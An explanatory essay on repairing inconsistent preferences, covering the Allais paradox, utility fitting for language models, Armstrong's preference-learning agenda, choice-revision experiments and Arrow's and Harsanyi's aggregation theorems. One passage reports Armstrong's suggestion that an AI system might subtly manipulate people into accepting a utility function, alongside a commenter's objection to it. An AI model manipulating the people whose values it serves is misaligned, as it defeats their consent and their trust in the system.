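| Lottery | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1m | Chance of $5m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B₁ | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| A₂ | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| B₂ | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

Many people prefer A₁ to B₁ because they would rather be sure of a million. The same people often prefer B₂ to A₂ because the chances of winning are similar and B₂'s prize is much larger.

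The differences are

A₁ − B₁ = (−0.01, 0.11, −0.10)
B₂ − A₂ = (0.01, −0.11, 0.10).

The two preferences cancel when each has a weight of one half, so no utility function fits both choices. We can also show this by setting u($0) = 0, u($5m) = 1 and u($1m) = x. Preferring A₁ to B₁ requires 0.11x > 0.10, so x > 10/11, but preferring B₂ to A₂ requires x < 10/11.

The conflict comes from independence, which lets us remove whatever the two gambles in a pair share. A₁ and B₁ share an 89 per cent chance of $1m, and A₂ and B₂ share an 89 per cent chance of nothing. Once these are removed, both pairs offer the same choice between $1m for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5m.

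### Three ways to repair the list

The most direct repair is to discard as few comparisons as possible so that some utility function fits the rest. For the Allais choices, discarding either one works equally well. This method suits mistakes that are rare but can be of any size, such as pressing the wrong button. But it is slow, because the problem is NP-hard. Even when every outcome is certain, it amounts to finding a minimum feedback arc set.

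Another method keeps every comparison but lets the utility function miss some of them by a small amount. We fix the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, and minimise the total shortfall

Σ max(0, −u·dᵢ).

If we didn't fix the two ends, we could give every outcome the same utility and report no error. The shortfall is convex, so a computer can find its minimum quickly, again by linear programming. For the Allais choices, the total shortfall is zero at x = 10/11, where the person is indifferent in both cases. Least-squares repair also replaced the definite preferences in the simple cycle with ties.

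The two methods can point in opposite directions. Suppose someone prefers

- $1m for certain to a 95 per cent chance of $5m, which requires x > 0.95
- a 10 per cent chance of $5m to an 11 per cent chance of $1m, which requires x < 0.91
- a 10 per cent chance of $5m to a 12 per cent chance of $1m, which requires x < 0.83.

Discarding the fewest comparisons removes the choice of the certain million and leaves x below 0.83. Minimising the shortfall gives x = 0.95, which contradicts the other two choices. The choice of the certain million outweighs them because a change in x affects average utility about nine times as much when the million is certain as when its chance is 11 per cent. If the person must then choose between $1m and a 90 per cent chance of $5m, the first repair favours the gamble and the second favours the million. Minimising the shortfall makes sense if people make small errors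 in average utility more often than large ones, but less sense if they find small probabilities as easy to judge as certainties.

The remaining method fits a model of noisy choice. In a common version, the person chooses p over q with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−λ u·d)),

where λ measures how reliable they are. The closer two lotteries are in average utility, the nearer the choice comes to a coin toss. We then look for the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. This also amounts to minimising a convex error, but the error now comes from an explicit theory of how people make mistakes. For the Allais choices, the best fit is again x = 10/11, and the model treats both answers as coin tosses.

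This model makes two predictions that we can test. Whatever the value of x, it can't make both of the usual Allais choices more likely than not, and people who contradict themselves should prefer B₁ and A₂ as often as they prefer A₁ and B₂. The Allais choices became famous because the contradictions mostly go one way. Independent random errors don't explain that, so a repair that averages out the contradictions will probably remove something that people consistently care about.

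### Fitting utilities to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted a noisy-choice model to the answers of 23 large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They used 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked the models which of two they would prefer. They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times. In their model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², so that

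P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The fit improved as the models became more capable, and for the largest models the chance of a cycle among three random outcomes fell below 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues also included lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery separately and compared it with the average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller for more capable models. This comparison tests for expected utility, but to repair a model's preferences between lotteries, they would have needed to enforce it by requiring each lottery's mean utility to equal the average of its prizes' mean utilities.

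The question format explains some of the results. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and sometimes gave the same letter when the options were swapped. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues count such same-letter answers as indifference, and found that this improved their model's predictions. But the answers could equally reflect a gap in preferences, since a model that couldn't compare $3,000 with a car might still prefer $10,000 to the car.

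*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) offers evidence that the answer format can create a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when it compared lives on a scale with no neutral point, but it chose "No preference" for every pair once the scale included one. The model may have learned to give the neutral answer whenever it can, so this doesn't prove that the ranking was meaningless. But a procedure that offered only two answers would have recorded strict preferences between pairs for which the model chose "No preference" when that option was available.

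Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, object to treating a model's preferences as one ranking with noise. They asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If there is one ranking and the noise is independent with the same distribution for every item, choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if a model usually picks i over j and j over k, it should pick i over k at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models' choices violated this condition by more than sampling error could explain, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed.

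This result is weaker evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' model than it seems, because they allow each outcome its own variance. An outcome with a very large variance is chosen close to half the time against any other, which can violate the condition even if there is only one ranking. Cycles of majority choices are stronger evidence, since neither model allows them. In one dilemma about which person a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B usually chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

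Chawla and colleagues' alternative is a mixture of rankings. For each answer, the model picks one of several coherent rankings at random and chooses noisily according to it. This often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. Describing a model's choices on a task took anywhere from one ranking to the equivalent of nearly five. OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations had one of the highest figures, 4.86. Cities have a correct order by population, so several rankings can be a sign of confusion as well as of several sets of values.

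A single ranking predicts the choices of some newer models well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven of these models and correctly predicted 94 per cent of new choices on average, but it also reports a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behaviour.

Predicting choices between outcomes isn't enough to predict choices between lotteries, which also depend on how strong the preferences are. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested these strengths by asking language models what a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, then once they have the $20 item, they should be indifferent between keeping it and paying $10 to swap it for the $30 one. The models' answers were too inconsistent in this respect for one utility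 function to summarise them.

### Keeping independence without a single utility function

If a finite list of preferences passes the test, usually many utility functions fit it. A procedure can keep them all instead of choosing one, as in Nau's account of incomplete preferences, and record a preference only where they all give the same ranking. Suppose someone has said only that they prefer A₁ to B₁ and that they like more money better. Any x between 10/11 and 1 fits. For every such x, $1m ranks above a 90 per cent chance of $5m, so that preference follows from what the person said. Whether $1m ranks above a 95 per cent chance of $5m depends on x, so the procedure records no preference between those two.

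This stores preferences between infinitely many lotteries in a small space. It adds only the preferences that independence and transitivity require, because the functions all agree on a new comparison exactly when the difference between its two lotteries is a sum of positive multiples of differences already on the list. Linear programming can check this condition for any two lotteries.

Independence can still have odd consequences when preferences are incomplete. Suppose someone can't compare family time with time spent writing a novel, and every function in their set gives each activity a value proportional to the hours spent on it. A coin toss will give them four hours of one or the other. That averages two hours of each, so every function ranks the toss above one hour of each for certain. Yet they prefer neither result of the toss to the certain option. *Incompleteness, Independence, and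 Negative Dominance* (2023) develops a rival theory that rules out such preferences. Under its principle of Negative Dominance, someone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. In cases like this one, the principle conflicts with independence.

Hara and colleagues go further and ask what independence alone implies. Their answer uses groups of utility functions, which they call coalitions. An agent likes p at least as much as q exactly when every coalition contains at least one function that gives p at least as high an average utility as q. Adding the other axioms restricts the coalitions. With continuity and a finite set of outcomes, the results are as follows.

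| Further condition | What the coalitions look like |
| --- | --- |
| None | Any groups of utility functions |
| Transitivity | Each coalition has one member, so all the functions must agree |
| Completeness | Any two coalitions share a member |
| Completeness, and no cycles of strict preference | All the coalitions share a member |
| Completeness and transitivity | There is only one utility function |

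Majority voting among Ana, Bilal and Chloe fits this scheme. The coalitions are the three possible pairs of friends, and any two pairs share a member, so the group can compare any two options. No friend belongs to all three pairs, which makes the cycle possible. Hara and colleagues apply the same idea to one person, treating each utility function as a "self".

If all the coalitions share a function, nothing beats the option that function ranks highest, so the agent can always act even if its preferences aren't transitive. Hara and colleagues show that such an agent can still prefer one lottery to another yet accept a lower price for the one it prefers. Asking people to price lotteries is therefore an unreliable way to find out which they prefer.

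### Preferences that may not need repair

None of these representations can accommodate the Allais choices, because those choices violate independence. Someone who wants to keep both choices can adopt a theory without full independence, such as Buchak's risk-weighted utility, or describe the outcomes in more detail.

Winning nothing with B₁ means having turned down a certain million, which may feel much worse than winning nothing with B₂. Suppose the regret lowers the utility of that outcome from 0 to −r. Preferring A₁ to B₁ now requires

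0.11x − 0.10 + 0.01r > 0.

If x = 0.9, any r above 0.1 is enough, and the person still prefers B₂ to A₂. The differences no longer cancel, because the two ways of getting nothing have separate entries. Under Gustafsson's rule for telling outcomes apart, this description is legitimate only if it is reasonable to care about the regret.

The reason for an inconsistency therefore matters more than its size. If someone gives different answers to the same question and the options are nearly equal, a noisy-choice model is a sensible repair. If one answer conflicts with many others and looks like a slip, discarding it does little harm. But when many people make the same pair of conflicting choices and can explain why, as in the Allais paradox, there is less reason to assume a mistake. A repair procedure should at least show them the two choices and the argument from independence before changing either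 choice.

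## Asking people to resolve their own inconsistencies

Neither minimal-edit repair nor HodgeResolve helps Worsnip's academic choose between writing, volunteering and television. If a friend pointed out the cycle in his preferences, he might say that he doesn't want tiredness to decide how he spends his Saturdays. He prefers television to writing only because he is tired, so this meta-preference would lead him to drop that preference. The two that remain put writing first and television last.

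This repair uses the academic's reasons, which a preference graph leaves out, and he makes the decision himself. But he may also want to stop work from taking over his weekends, which would support a different repair, or he may have no view. A procedure based on meta-preferences therefore has to find them, weigh them against each other and handle cases sensibly when there are none.

Armstrong's early model rarely asked people to resolve their inconsistencies, because it only predicted how they would resolve each conflict if asked. A commenter on *CEV-inspired models* asked why the system shouldn't simulate the person until further thought would no longer change their views (reflective equilibrium), and then ask which preferences they endorsed. The reply was that reflective equilibrium is harder to define and model.

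### Values that count against each other

In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), Armstrong gives each value a weight for how strongly the person holds it. A value can count for or against a goal or another value. His example is someone who likes bacon but wants to stay slim. The AI system adds up the weights of the values that affect each goal, then looks for the policy that best serves all the weighted goals.

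A value can cancel a goal but not reverse it. Suppose the person's wish to stay slim has a weight of 2, and their view that they shouldn't worry about being slim has a weight of 3. The goal then gets a weight of 0 rather than −1, because someone who doesn't want to worry about being slim doesn't necessarily want to be fat.

When two values count against each other, the result depends on which one the system applies first. Armstrong's method puts the values in some order and calculates an adjusted weight for each:

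w*(v) = max(0, w(v) + Σ w*(v′)e(v′, v)).

Here w(v) is the original weight of value v, and e(v′, v) is how much another value v′ counts for v, which is negative if v′ counts against v. The sum covers only the values before v in the order. The method repeats this for every possible order and averages the results.

Suppose someone believes they should stick to their plans, with a weight of 2, and be spontaneous, with a weight of 1. If each value counts against the other with e = −1, the results are as follows.

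| Order | Sticking to plans | Spontaneity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plans first | 2 | max(0, 1 − 2) = 0 |
| Spontaneity first | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The method always gives an answer, even when values count for or against each other in a circle. Armstrong claimed no deeper justification for it. He wanted an adequate result rather than an elegant one, which meant avoiding disaster by the person's current standards and giving their strong values a strong influence. In this example, the average is a compromise that neither order produces.

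People also have to decide about things they have never considered. Armstrong imagines someone with no opinion on liposuction, who would oppose it if they first heard of it as a way for lazy people to cheat, but favour it if they first heard of it as a way for efficient people to optimise. His system would average the opinions they would form in futures where they thought about the question without undue influence. He calls the choice of these futures and their probabilities vitally important, but says he has not yet settled it.

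The average may also match nothing the person will ever want. If they are equally likely to end up caring a great deal about something or not at all, the system will act on a moderate concern they won't have in either case.

### The 2019 research agenda

In 2019, Armstrong expanded these ideas into a research agenda for combining one person's preferences into a utility function. He chose a utility function mainly because he expected it to be more stable than other kinds of goal in an agent that can modify itself. He thought the approach had at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to a safe AI system, and a 95 per cent chance of producing ideas that would help other approaches.

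Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone can't reveal what people prefer, so the agenda looks for preferences in people's mental models. It starts with partial preferences, which compare two situations that differ in only one respect, such as being rich and being poor. To find more of them, the system uses short hypothetical questions, because long descriptions could sway people or create preferences they didn't have. It then groups similar preferences, extends them to new situations, puts them on a common scale and adds them up.

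Meta-preferences change the weights in this sum. For example, wanting to be more generous gives more weight to the person's generous preferences. But a meta-preference doesn't automatically override other preferences. A vague wish to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person.

Meta-preferences can conflict too. Someone may want a simple moral system but also believe that their values are fragile and should be preserved as they are. The method combines conflicting meta-preferences by weight, just as it combines ordinary preferences, and uses the result to adjust the level below.

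Each meta-preference can affect only preferences below it. Without this rule, "I want a simple moral system" could keep increasing its own weight, because it is simple. "I want complexity in my values" is also simple, so it could undermine itself. People may also have preferences about how the system combines preferences, such as giving extra weight to simple ones. The system first combines these preferences using its default method, then changes how it combines everything else.

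*Full toy model for preference learning* (Armstrong, 2019) works through the example of an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. One of the robot's meta-preferences is that its preferences about eggs and cubes should mirror each other, but this is only strong enough to make them nearly symmetrical. Another meta-preference, that only preferences involving the bins should matter, completely erases the robot's dislike of letting objects move along a conveyor belt.

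The erasure happens because meta-preferences act on the weights of the underlying preferences, which here are even smaller than the weight of the meta-preference. Armstrong admits that this may seem surprising, since the utilities at stake on the belt are large compared with the meta-preference's weight. A person who agreed to a mild general principle could unexpectedly lose something important in the same way.

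The example also shows that the method adds preferences that the robot doesn't have. The robot has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor, so the system gives both groups of positions the same average utility. Some positions on the belt then get a higher utility than the floor, although the robot dislikes every step that an egg takes along the belt. Least-squares repair fills gaps between unconnected options in a similar way.

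One reader valued good conscious experiences but didn't see how machine learning could extend this preference to every physical system when nobody knows which ones are conscious. Armstrong agreed that current methods couldn't do this. A commenter on *A theory of human values* objected that his scheme would use people's own meta-preferences to settle their final values, locking those values in before anyone has worked out how to do philosophy well. Armstrong said that the method would remove preferences based on factual errors, but that an evil person's utility function would still be evil.

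People may also reject the result because a machine produced it. Armstrong suggested involving them in producing it, and perhaps having the AI system subtly manipulate them into accepting a utility function known to be fairly safe. A commenter replied that people who found out would trust the system less and rebel more. Manipulation would also defeat the purpose of asking people, because their agreement would no longer be evidence that the repair was right.

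### Whether people correct their choices

When Allais presented his choice problem to Savage in Paris in 1952, Savage made the inconsistent choices. He later changed his answers and wrote that he had "corrected an error". If most people reacted like this, showing them their inconsistencies would be a good method of repair.

In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of the Allais problem, showed them arguments against the choices they had made, and asked them to choose again. The most common pattern was still the one that violated Savage's principle. But the choices were hypothetical, and the sample was too small for meaningful statistics.

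Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran a larger experiment with real money and prizes of up to $30. It had three stages:

1. Participants saw six axioms, including transitivity and independence, as rules illustrated with coloured circles. For each rule, they decided whether it should make a later choice for them.
2. They chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules.
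3. They saw the cases where they had broken a rule they wanted to follow. They could change their choices, give up the rule, do some of each, or leave everything as it was.

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, participants accepted the axioms about 85 per cent of the time. The study also included six control rules that reversed the axioms, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". Participants accepted these only about 10 per cent of the time, so they weren't just agreeing with everything. According to the appendix, 60 per cent of participants accepted all six axioms.

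People who wanted a rule to choose for them broke it about as often as people who didn't. When those who wanted the rule saw that their lottery choices broke it, they changed the choices in 47 per cent of cases and gave up the rule in 13 per cent. In just over a third of cases, they kept both.

The results differed between axioms. Under the sure-thing principle, a form of independence, a choice shouldn't depend on outcomes that are the same under both options. Among participants who wanted to follow this principle but broke it, 34 per cent changed their choices and 16 per cent gave up the principle.

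*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the experiment and repeated part of it with 451 people. It confirmed that people want to follow the axioms, but found evidence that they see violations as mistakes for only two of the six. One is transitivity, and the other is the rule that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the others is removed. The paper found no such evidence for independence.

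Asking people therefore looks more promising for repairing cycles than for repairing preferences between gambles. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more demanding axioms even when someone points them out. If so, a clearer explanation might change the result.

Revising a choice doesn't prove that someone has understood the axiom, though. In a separate online experiment on the independence axiom, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people with lower scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom. These people may have made more careless mistakes and been glad to correct them, but they may also have been quicker to defer to a rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck describe this analysis as only suggestive.

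Choices about retirement savings give some support to Savage's view. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) showed 596 Cornell students where their investment choices conflicted and let them reconsider. The revised choices were on average more consistent with almost all the axioms. The choices were hypothetical, as in the 1974 experiment.

### Hearing an argument for the other side

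According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), both kinds of experiment involve some "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck explained the axioms in general terms before people chose. Slovic and Tversky argued with people about choices they had already made.

Economists at the University of Osnabrück repeated Slovic and Tversky's test with 147 people and real payments. Each person made two Allais-type choices. Those who broke the sure-thing principle then read an argument for following it, and those who followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it.

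| First choices | Argument they read | Moved to the side it supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broke the principle (60 people) | For the principle | 32 (53%) |
| Followed the principle (87 people) | For Allais's pattern | 31 (36%) |

About 41 per cent of people broke the principle both before and after reading the arguments. Their violations were split about evenly between the two directions at first, but afterwards 50 of the 61 followed Allais's pattern. The arguments removed many violations that nobody had a good reason to defend, but also led people to commit new ones for a reason.

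Some people might simply have obeyed the experimenter. But in a related experiment, people were equally likely to switch whether they saw both arguments or only the opposing one, which suggests that the arguments persuaded them. It also means a repair procedure can't assume that reflection will lead people to accept the independence axiom. A procedure that explained only Savage's argument would make people look more committed to the axiom than they would be after hearing both sides.

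### The order of the arguments

In 2008, a commenter called Marcello raised a broader objection to Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolating what people want. The order in which someone hears arguments, and even their mood, could affect which ones they come to trust. Early conclusions affect how they judge later arguments, so a small difference at the start could lead to very different values. That difference might be as small as the first few words of a description, as in Armstrong's liposuction example.

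One proposed reply is for the system to show the person several orders of the arguments and the conclusion they would reach after each one, then ask what they think. This could help. If the person in Armstrong's example learned that the words "lazy" and "efficient" would decide their opinion, they might ignore both and think about the risks of surgery.

The commenter who proposed this admitted that it depends on being able to simulate the person and is far from a general solution. Ten arguments can be presented in more than 3.6 million orders. Nobody could consider every order, so the system would have to select or summarise them, and its selection could influence the person's answer. The order of the examples in the summary and the person's mood while reading it could also influence the answer. If a different summary would have led to a different verdict, the system could report that too,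 but the new report would have the same problem.

A higher-level preference might stop this regress, but people may not have one. One commenter in the same discussion replied that most people's preferences go up two levels at most. Another had noticed that people who discover a tension between their values often settle it by feeling and social pressure rather than by principle. If so, mood would also affect the final verdict.

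The system could act only on conclusions that the person would reach whatever the order, much as Yudkowsky wanted an AI to act only where people agree. This avoids choosing an order, but it may leave few conclusions to act on. Armstrong's averaging always gives an answer, but it needs a probability for each course of reflection, and he hasn't said where these would come from.

Some defenders of extrapolation accept that the result may be partly random. They argue that several futures could all be very good, so a random choice between them would still be good. This is reasonable when the person would be happy with any of the results, but less reassuring if one line of reflection would lead them to think the result of another was terrible.

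### Whether there is a coherent preference to find

Behavioural welfare economics tries to work out what is good for people whose choices break the usual axioms. A common approach treats these violations as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Critics call this approach preference purification.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that the approach assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, whose preferences the economist is supposed to uncover. But there may be no such agent. Suppose Dev buys cake when it is next to the till and fruit when the cake is further away. He may have made no error of reasoning, and may simply want cake more when he can see it. If so, correcting all his errors would not reveal which he "really" prefers.

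The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended the economists. Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, separates the critique into three claims and questions each of them:

- Purified preferences have no basis in psychology.
- There is little evidence about what they are.
- Policy should make it easier for people to choose, not try to satisfy purified preferences.

In their answer, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante and colleagues acknowledged that Hausman did not fully endorse the approach they were attacking.

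Purification can also be defended without assuming an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality (roughly, how people reason) from structural rationality (roughly, whether their attitudes fit together). If purification aims only at structural rationality, purified preferences are ones that would fit together, whether or not the person ever held them. The paper accepts that this account still faces two serious challenges.

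This defence answers the psychological objection, but it makes the choice of repair more important. There are usually many coherent sets of preferences close to the person's own, and coherence alone gives no reason to choose one over another. Thoma (2020) describes Sugden's critique as powerful, and asks how economists can assess the welfare of people whose choices change with the context without imposing their own views.

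Armstrong can accept most of the critique, because he says that his method constructs a utility function rather than discovering one. One commenter on his agenda argued that preferences exist only within some model of a person, so there are no "actual preferences" against which an AI system could check its results. This view removes the need for an inner agent, but it also leaves no independent test of whether the repair is correct, so the best available test is whether the person accepts it.

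It therefore matters whether people revise their own preferences or a system predicts how they would revise them. When Savage changed his answers, he reasoned his way to a new preference, and nobody had to assume that he had held it all along. An AI system that predicts the same change and acts on it relies on a decision that the person hasn't made. Given the Osnabrück results, it would also have to predict which argument the person would find convincing.

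### How coherent a person wants to be

People may not want to resolve every inconsistency. Novikov (2022), in *Humanity as an entity*, describes coherence as a trade-off. An AI system guided by human values would resolve contradictions only as far as those values favoured doing so. Most people would want to give up preferences that are based on delusions or cause great suffering. But at some point they might say that removing more contradictions would destroy part of who they are.

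This could explain why some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants kept both an axiom and the choices that broke it. They may have valued the axiom as a general guide without wanting to follow it every time. Or they may have been tired or failed to see the conflict. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so a procedure shouldn't automatically treat an unresolved conflict as a considered decision.

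Using people's values to decide how far to go also requires a way to find out what those values imply, and they may be inconsistent on this question too. A commenter on Armstrong's early model suggested using an initial procedure to decide how the next version should treat intransitive preferences, then repeating the process. The commenter noted that the process might settle on one answer, switch back and forth forever, or produce wildly unreasonable results. It might also settle on different answers depending on the initial procedure.

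Novikov accepts that the process needs a starting rule to produce an answer, but argues that the AI system should be able to change that rule later. Otherwise the system would be stuck with the designers' first guess, and groups could exploit the rule, for instance by altering themselves to care intensely about one issue. A reader doubted that a model of human values would be more reliable about its own methods than about ordinary questions. If the model is wrong about what people want, it may also be wrong about how they want it corrected.

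Armstrong's 2018 method gives people some say in how their inconsistencies are resolved. They can favour or oppose different procedures for resolving their values, and the method takes a weighted sum of the results of the procedures they favour. Every procedure produces a consistent set of goals, so someone who wants to keep a contradiction can influence which consistent goals the system adopts but can't stop it from removing the contradiction.

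Leaving the contradiction in place also causes problems. Someone who keeps a cycle in their preferences is still vulnerable to the dean's trades, and any choice the system makes for them will go against one of those preferences. A group that adds up its members' utilities can't include this person without first repairing their preferences.

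## Combining coherent individuals into a coherent group preference

A group's preferences can be incoherent even when every member's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Ana, Bilal and Chloe were each coherent, but their majority preferences were cyclic. Two theorems from the 1950s, by the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi, limit what any rule for combining preferences can achieve. Arrow's theorem is about rankings, and Harsanyi's is about preferences between lotteries.

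### Arrow's theorem

Arrow looked for a rule that turns everyone's rankings into a group ranking and meets four conditions:

- The rule accepts any combination of individual rankings and always returns a complete and transitive ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences the group always adopts.

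Arrow proved that no rule for two or more people meets all four conditions when there are at least three options. The condition about pairs is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it differs from the independence axiom for lotteries.

Majority voting can produce a cycle, so it fails the first condition. The Borda count always produces a ranking but fails the condition about pairs. Suppose Ana ranks the beach first, the museum second and a hike third, while Bilal ranks the museum first, the beach second and the hike third. The beach and the museum tie with three points each. If Ana moves the museum below the hike, the museum drops to two points and the beach wins, although neither friend has changed how they rank the beach against the museum.

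The new result isn't obviously wrong, because Ana now puts another outing between the beach and the museum, which may mean she prefers the beach more strongly than before. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls the condition an unfortunate idea and blames Arrow's use of it on the positivist philosophy of the time. Without the condition, a rule can take account of how strong people's preferences are.

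### Harsanyi's theorem

Preferences between lotteries contain information about strength. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that the group satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, just as its members do. He also assumed that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities,

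W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b.

These assumptions allow negative weights. We can make every weight positive by strengthening the unanimity condition. Under the stronger condition, if everyone likes one lottery at least as much as another, and someone likes it more, the group must prefer it.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with two people, Ann and Bob, who each receive a piece of fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. For the group, two bananas have utility 1 and two coconuts 0. An apple has utility 0.8 for Ann, and a strawberry has utility 0.5 for Bob. We want to find the group's utility for giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry.

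1. Toss a coin. On heads, Ann gets the apple and Bob gets the strawberry. On tails, both get coconuts.
2. Compare this with another coin toss. On heads, Ann gets the apple and Bob gets a coconut. On tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob gets the strawberry.
3. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both cases, so she is indifferent. Bob is indifferent for the same reason, so the group must be indifferent too.
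4. The group's average utilities for the two tosses are therefore equal. Since two coconuts have utility 0, W(apple, strawberry) = W(apple, coconut) + W(coconut, strawberry).
5. When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's preferences matter. She is indifferent between an apple and an 80 per cent chance of a banana, so W(apple, coconut) = 0.8 × W(banana, coconut). In the same way, W(coconut, strawberry) = 0.5 × W(coconut, banana).

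If we write *a* for W(banana, coconut) and *b* for W(coconut, banana), the apple and strawberry together are worth 0.8*a* + 0.5*b*. By the same reasoning, two bananas are worth *a* + *b* = 1. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, the apple and strawberry are worth 0.68, which is better than giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, worth 0.6. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2, the apple and strawberry are worth 0.74, which is worse than the banana and coconut, worth 0.8.

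This proof assumes that we can combine any outcome for Ann with any outcome for Bob. Other proofs do without this assumption, but then the weights may not be unique.

*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI system that combines everyone's preferences. If the system satisfies the axioms but doesn't maximise a weighted sum, it can choose an option that everyone likes less than an available alternative. An example in the comments shows this happening when the weights depend on the subject. Alice assigns a utility of 10 to a cure for prostate cancer and 15 to a cure for breast cancer, and Bob assigns them 100 and 150. Suppose the system counts Bob double on prostate cancer because it mostly affects men, and Alice double on breast cancer because it mostly affects women. The totals are 10 + 200 = 210 for prostate cancer and 30 + 150 = 180 for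 breast cancer, so the system chooses the prostate cancer cure even though both of them prefer the breast cancer cure.

### Where the weights come from

For the three friends, Harsanyi's theorem rules out no coherent group preference. Ana's utilities for the beach, the museum and the hike were 1, 0.8 and 0. Bilal's were 0, 1 and 0.3, and Chloe's were 0.5, 0 and 1. Given any two different lotteries over these outings, at least one friend strictly prefers the first and at least one strictly prefers the second. Unanimity therefore never applies, and positive weights can produce any of the six possible orders. Equal weights put the museum first. Doubling Chloe's weight puts the hike first, and tripling Ana's instead puts the beach first.

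Harsanyi thought that anyone who accepts his conditions has to act as if they could compare different people's utilities. Philosophers disagree about whether his theorem assumes such comparisons or provides them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Jacob Nebel that it does neither. The theorem shows that some set of weights represents the group's preferences, but a group that has no preferences yet can't use it to decide which weights to adopt.

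One way to set the weights is to require impartiality, meaning that it makes no difference who has which level of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that everyone then has the same utility function of well-being, apart from constants that don't affect comparisons. But applying this principle requires knowing when two people are equally well off.

Even an equally weighted sum of utilities may not maximise total well-being, as Amartya Sen pointed out. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 units and another with none have about 3.2. The equal split has the higher total utility, although total well-being is the same. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply to Sen by assuming that a utilitarian ranking of riskless options already exists. They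 prove that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then use a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. Their result defends the link with utilitarianism but doesn't determine the weights.

Armstrong's early model put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 before adding them. This range normalisation needs no judgement about well-being, and economists call the resulting rule relative utilitarianism. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) derives this rule from equal treatment of individuals, a weak version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and conditions on how groups combine.

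The drawback is that an option nobody chooses can affect the result. If the hiking trail closes, we have to rescale the other two options, even though the hike was in last place.

| | Beach | Museum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1 | 0 |
| Bilal | 0 | 1 |
| Chloe | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 |

The beach now wins. Ana's slight preference for it over the museum (1 against 0.8) has become as large as Bilal's preference for the museum.

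According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Arrow noticed in 1951 that such scales are sensitive to dominated options. An option is dominated if some alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. The paper's measure sets the scales using only undominated options, much as Armstrong suggested for Bob's whippings. Leaving out dominated options wouldn't help the friends, because the hike is Chloe's favourite and so isn't dominated.

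Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler proved in 1977 that the problem is general. They considered rules that use everyone's von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences but attach no meaning to the unit or zero point of anyone's utility. If there are at least four options, any such rule either has a dictator or fails one of three conditions:

- It respects unanimity.
- It gives the same preferences over a smaller set of options when we ignore the others.
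- Small changes in people's preferences never cause a sudden change in the group's.

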